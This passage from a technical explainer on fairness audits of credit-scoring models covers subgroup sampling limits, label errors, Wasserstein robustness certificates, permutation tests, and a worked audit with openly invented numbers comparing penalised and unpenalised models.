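The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are combined, and six yes-or-no attributes give 64. In a sample of 10,000 people, a subgroup with 50 members has a sampling floor of 0.044 against everyone else. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) identifies the small size of such subgroups as a weakness of methods that evaluate every one, and mentions a newer distance, maximum subgroup discrepancy, that needs fewer people. Finding the subgroup with the largest discrepancy is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning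 methods often work. Testing 64 subgroups at the 5% level produces about three false alarms on average when no real differences exist.

Wrong group labels can make gaps look smaller. If a share e of the people recorded in each group belongs to the other, and these errors are unrelated to the score, the measured gap at every threshold shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, and so does the measured W1. With 10% of labels wrong in each group, a true W1 of 0.10 is measured as 0.08. If the errors depend on the score, the measured W1 can be too high or too low.

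Missing labels leave a range of possible gaps. If a tenth of each group has no label, the share of the whole group above a cut-off can differ from the share among labelled members by up to 10 percentage points, so the true gap can differ from the measured one by up to 20 points. An auditor can narrow this range by obtaining labels for a random sample of the unlabelled people.

### When the population changes

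An audit measures fairness only for the people in its sample. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people from standard datasets and computed group fairness measures on each. They found that the measures varied widely, whether they retrained the classifier on each sample or trained it only once.

Their remedy is a certificate for the worst case over all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the sample. In its simplest form, every person's features may move by up to a fixed distance, so the certificate depends on how many people lie close to the decision boundary. The same idea gives a quick check on scores. If any score may move by up to δ, the gap at cut-off τ can be as large as

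P(S > τ − δ in group B) − P(S > τ + δ in group A)

or the same expression with the groups exchanged. In the running example the gap at 0.5 is zero, but if scores can move by 0.15, both people in B may pass and both in A may fail.

The certificate assumes that group labels and outcomes are correct and that their proportions stay fixed, so it does not cover a recession that lowers one group's repayment rate. Ehyaei and colleagues also calculate how large the Wasserstein distance must be, for a given sample size, for a certificate computed on the sample to cover the real population.

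A simpler precaution is to monitor scores after deployment. By the triangle inequality, the current W1 between the groups is at most the audited value plus the W1 distance each group's score distribution has moved since the audit. If W1 was 0.03 at the audit and the two distributions have moved by 0.01 and 0.02, the current value is at most 0.06. This check needs group labels but no outcomes, so a lender can use it without waiting years to learn who defaults.

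### An audit procedure

The audit needs scores from both the penalised and the unpenalised model for people whose data the developer did not use for training or for choosing λ.

1. Plot the signed gap, the share of B above the cut-off minus the share of A, at every cut-off. Mark the largest gap and the cut-offs in use.
2. Compute exact W1 by sorting, and run a permutation test.
3. Compare the standard deviation of the scores and the rank-based gap between the two models.
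4. For each group, compute the prediction error, the calibration gap and the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank people.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for combinations of attributes and within levels of legitimate features, wherever there are enough people.
6. Store the audit scores for later monitoring.

The plot should include every cut-off. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that equal rates at a finite list of cut-offs do not establish parity when the score can take infinitely many values. The gap always vanishes at extreme cut-offs, where everyone gets the same decision, so small gaps there mean little. The sign of the gap also matters. When Becker and colleagues removed sex from the inputs of a model for German Credit, the average gap in true positive rates fell from 0.083 to 0.048, but it went from almost entirely against women to almost entirely in their favour.

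For the permutation test, the auditor pools all the scores, reassigns the group labels at random many times, and recomputes W1 each time. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the observed W1. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a test is exact when the hypothesis is that two distributions are identical, as strong demographic parity requires. For equalised odds, the auditor shuffles the group labels separately among people with each outcome.

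The same shuffling can mislead when the hypothesis concerns only a single measure, such as average error. Suppose the groups have 900 and 100 people and equal average errors, but the smaller group's errors have twice the standard deviation. By the variance formulas of DiCiccio and colleagues, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time then gives them about 25% of the time. Dividing the difference in average error by its estimated standard error, in the real data and after every shuffle, corrects this in large samples.

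A p-value also does not measure the size of a gap. On the large Adult dataset, every disparity that Becker and colleagues measured was significant at the 1% level, including some of about 0.05. On the much smaller German Credit data, a gap of 0.048 had a p-value of 0.32. They advise against a fixed pass mark and recommend investigating the causes of any large disparity.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lender trains one model without the penalty and one with it, then tests both on 1,000 people from each group. To keep the arithmetic short, each model gives only five different scores.

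| Model | Score | People in A | Of whom repaid | People in B | Of whom repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.1 | 150 | 15 | 50 | 5 |
| | 0.3 | 250 | 75 | 150 | 45 |
| | 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 250 | 125 |
| | 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 300 | 210 |
| | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 250 | 225 |
| Penalty | 0.3 | 120 | 15 | 70 | 10 |
| | 0.4 | 250 | 75 | 150 | 48 |
| | 0.5 | 310 | 155 | 260 | 142 |
| | 0.6 | 210 | 135 | 310 | 222 |
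| | 0.7 | 110 | 90 | 210 | 188 |

The unpenalised model's scores are 0.2 apart, and the gaps between the groups in the four intervals between neighbouring scores are 10, 20, 25 and 15 points. The penalised model's scores are 0.1 apart, and the gaps are 5, 15, 20 and 10 points. Group B is ahead in every interval for both models.

| Check | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Largest gap | 25 points | 20 points |
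| Standard deviation of all scores | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| W1 divided by standard deviation | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Rank-based gap | 0.156 | 0.118 |
| Squared error, A and B | 0.192, 0.184 | 0.216, 0.204 |
| AUC, A and B | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.76 |
| Calibration gap, A and B | 0, 0 | 0.068, 0.112 |

W1 fell by 64%, but the rank-based gap fell by only 25%, and the scores now have half their former spread. At the lender's cut-off of 0.55, the gap fell from 25 points to 20. At a cut-off of 0.8, it would fall from 15 points to zero, but only because the penalised model gives nobody a score that high.

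Sampling noise does not explain the remaining W1 of 0.05. With 1,000 people per group and these score distributions, the sampling floor is about 0.006, so a permutation test would almost certainly find no value as large after shuffling the group labels. With 50 people per group, the floor would be 0.026, and the same W1 would be weak evidence of a difference.

The calibration gaps disadvantage group B. Its members score 0.544 on average, but 61% of them repay, so a lender who sets interest rates by score would charge them too much. Members of A score 0.494 on average, and 47% repay.

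The lender can undo the compression by stretching the new scores back to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, using the same rule for both groups. Everyone keeps their rank, so every decision stays the same if the cut-off moves from 0.55 to 0.6. The calibration gaps fall to 0.024 in each group, and W1 rises to 0.10. The lender should report the W1 of 0.10, because 0.05 of the apparent improvement of 0.09 came from the compression.
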